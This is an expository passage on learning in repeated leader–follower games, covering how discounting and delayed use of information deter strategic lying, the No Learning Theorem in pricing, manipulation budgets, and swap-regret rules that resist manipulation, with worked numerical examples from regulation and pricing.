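A lie costs the agent something now and pays off only when the enforcer acts on it. Haghtalab, Lykouris and colleagues (2022), in *Learning in Stackelberg Games with Non-myopic Agents*, use this to make lying unattractive. Suppose the agent values a payoff in the next round at γ times the same payoff now, where γ is below 1, and payoffs in each round lie between 0 and 1. If the enforcer waits D rounds before using a response, everything the agent can gain from a lie is worth at most

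γ^D / (1 − γ)

today, so the agent won't tell a lie that costs more than that. The next table shows how long the enforcer has to wait to rule out any lie that costs the agent more than 5% of the largest possible payoff.

| Value of the next round relative to this one (γ) | Rounds the enforcer has to wait |
|---|---|
| 0.9 | 51 |
| 0.99 | 757 |
| 0.999 | 9,899 |

In the two-target example, 5% of the largest payoff is 0.15. The attacker would no longer choose B when the defender covered A 60% of the time, because that lie would reduce its payoff by 0.6. It might still lie when the defender covers A more than about 71% of the time, because the two targets are then worth nearly the same to the attacker. The defender could therefore safely cover A 71% of the time and lose 0.29, which is much closer to the 0.25 it would lose to an honest attacker than to 0.5.

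Haghtalab and colleagues designed learning algorithms that tolerate these small remaining lies. But the method works only if the agent cares less about the future than the enforcer does. A large company may well be more patient than an agency whose head changes every few years.

An old result about pricing suggests that a seller can't profit from learning about an equally patient buyer. Albert, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Is Learning Effective in Dynamic Strategic Interactions?*, call it the No Learning Theorem. Suppose a buyer values an item at 8, 35 or 96, with equal probability, and the seller offers it repeatedly. The best fixed price is 96, which earns 32 per round on average. Asking 96 first and dropping to 35 after a refusal doesn't improve on this, because a buyer who values the item at 96 gains nothing by paying 96, but gains 61 by refusing once and then paying 35. Under the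 theorem, no other pricing plan beats the fixed price.

Albert and colleagues show that pricing is an unusual case. Suppose the seller can charge only 22, 40 or 61. The best plan that ignores the buyer's responses earns 23.3 per round. The seller can earn 26.2 per round over two rounds by asking 61 first and, if the buyer refuses, choosing randomly between 22 and 61 so that the price averages 35. A buyer who values the item at 96 then prefers to pay 61 twice, for a total gain of 70, because refusing the first offer would bring an expected gain of only 61.

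They also prove that in games with randomly drawn follower payoffs, the leader can almost always gain from learning if there are many possible types and enough rounds. In their proof, the leader observes every round but uses what it has learned only in the last. A follower that lies therefore loses payoff in every earlier round and is rewarded only in the last one. This guarantees that the leader does better than it would without learning, but the improvement may be tiny because it all comes from one round.

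The leader also has to keep its promise not to use the information sooner. Without that commitment, economists expect a "ratchet effect", in which a firm holds back because it thinks its regulator will demand more next time if it performs well.

*Is Knowledge Power?* (Ananthakrishnan, Haghtalab and colleagues, 2024) studies a repeated game in which neither player has the right to commit first. Both choose their learning algorithms strategically, but only one knows the game fully. There is always an equilibrium in which the informed player earns what it would get by committing first in a single round. In some games, no equilibrium gives the other player its own equivalent payoff. That player either learns too little from the informed player's actions or can't use what it learns without driving the informed player to a different algorithm. An enforcer that starts out knowing less may therefore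 never overcome that disadvantage, however long it watches. If neither player knows the game fully, though, the less informed one sometimes does better.

### Learning rules that resist manipulation

How much harm manipulation can do depends on how much of it the agent can afford. In Güçlü, Bose and Başar (2026), *Learning under Bounded Manipulation for Quadratic Incentive Design*, a leader sets incentives using a running estimate of a number that only the follower knows. The follower prefers a wrong estimate and distorts its actions to produce one, within a budget for the total squared distortion. The leader's regret is its total shortfall compared with what it would have earned with full information. Over T rounds, the best regret it can guarantee is of the order of

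max(log T, min(C, T)),

where C is the follower's budget. If the budget stays fixed as the game gets longer, the average shortfall per round shrinks towards zero. If the follower can afford the same distortion in every round, the shortfall never goes away. A simple averaging rule achieves this guarantee, and the leader doesn't have to know the budget to use it.

A little manipulation can even help the leader if its learning rule is poor. Güçlü and colleagues give a rule that produces an average estimate of 0.46 when the true number is 1. The follower wants the estimate to be 3, and with a small budget it pushes the average up to 0.48, which is closer to the truth. If the follower has a larger budget, the distortion harms the leader more than the better estimate helps it.

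Another approach is to use learning rules that give the opponent no reason to vary its behaviour. *The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* (2026) defines a rule as manipulable if, in some game, an opponent can keep earning more against it than by committing to the best fixed strategy. Many standard rules only guarantee "no regret", meaning the learner does nearly as well as if it had always taken the best single action, such as checking a firm's sales every time. According to *Swap Regret and Correlated Equilibria Beyond Normal-Form Games* (2025), an opponent can manipulate common rules of this kind. An opponent can't manipulate rules with no "swap regret", which pass a stricter test. With such a rule, for instance, the enforcer could not have done noticeably better by checking costs on all the days when it checked sales.

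The guarantee is harder to achieve when several learners face the same opponent. *Non-manipulability and Approachability Beyond Two-Player Games* (Collina, Fullerton and colleagues, 2026) considers sellers in an online marketplace whose owner knows far more than they do. Even if every seller uses a rule with no swap regret, the owner may be able to manipulate them as a group. Collina and colleagues construct rules that prevent this, but the sellers must compute an equilibrium in every round. They prove that no fast method exists in general, unless a standard assumption in computer science is false. Agencies that regulate the same company would face the same difficulty, but they could avoid it by sharing secret random numbers and acting as a single learner.

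An agent can exploit an enforcer with a good fixed strategy even if nobody can manipulate the enforcer's learning rule. The big company described earlier keeps violating at random on 49% of occasions. An enforcer that learns without swap regret, and cares only about its own costs and catches, would still almost entirely stop inspecting it. Varying its behaviour could raise the company's gain only from about 2.45 to 2.5 per occasion. Committing to a 21% inspection rate would deter the company, but to choose that rate the enforcer has to know that a violation is worth 5 to the company.
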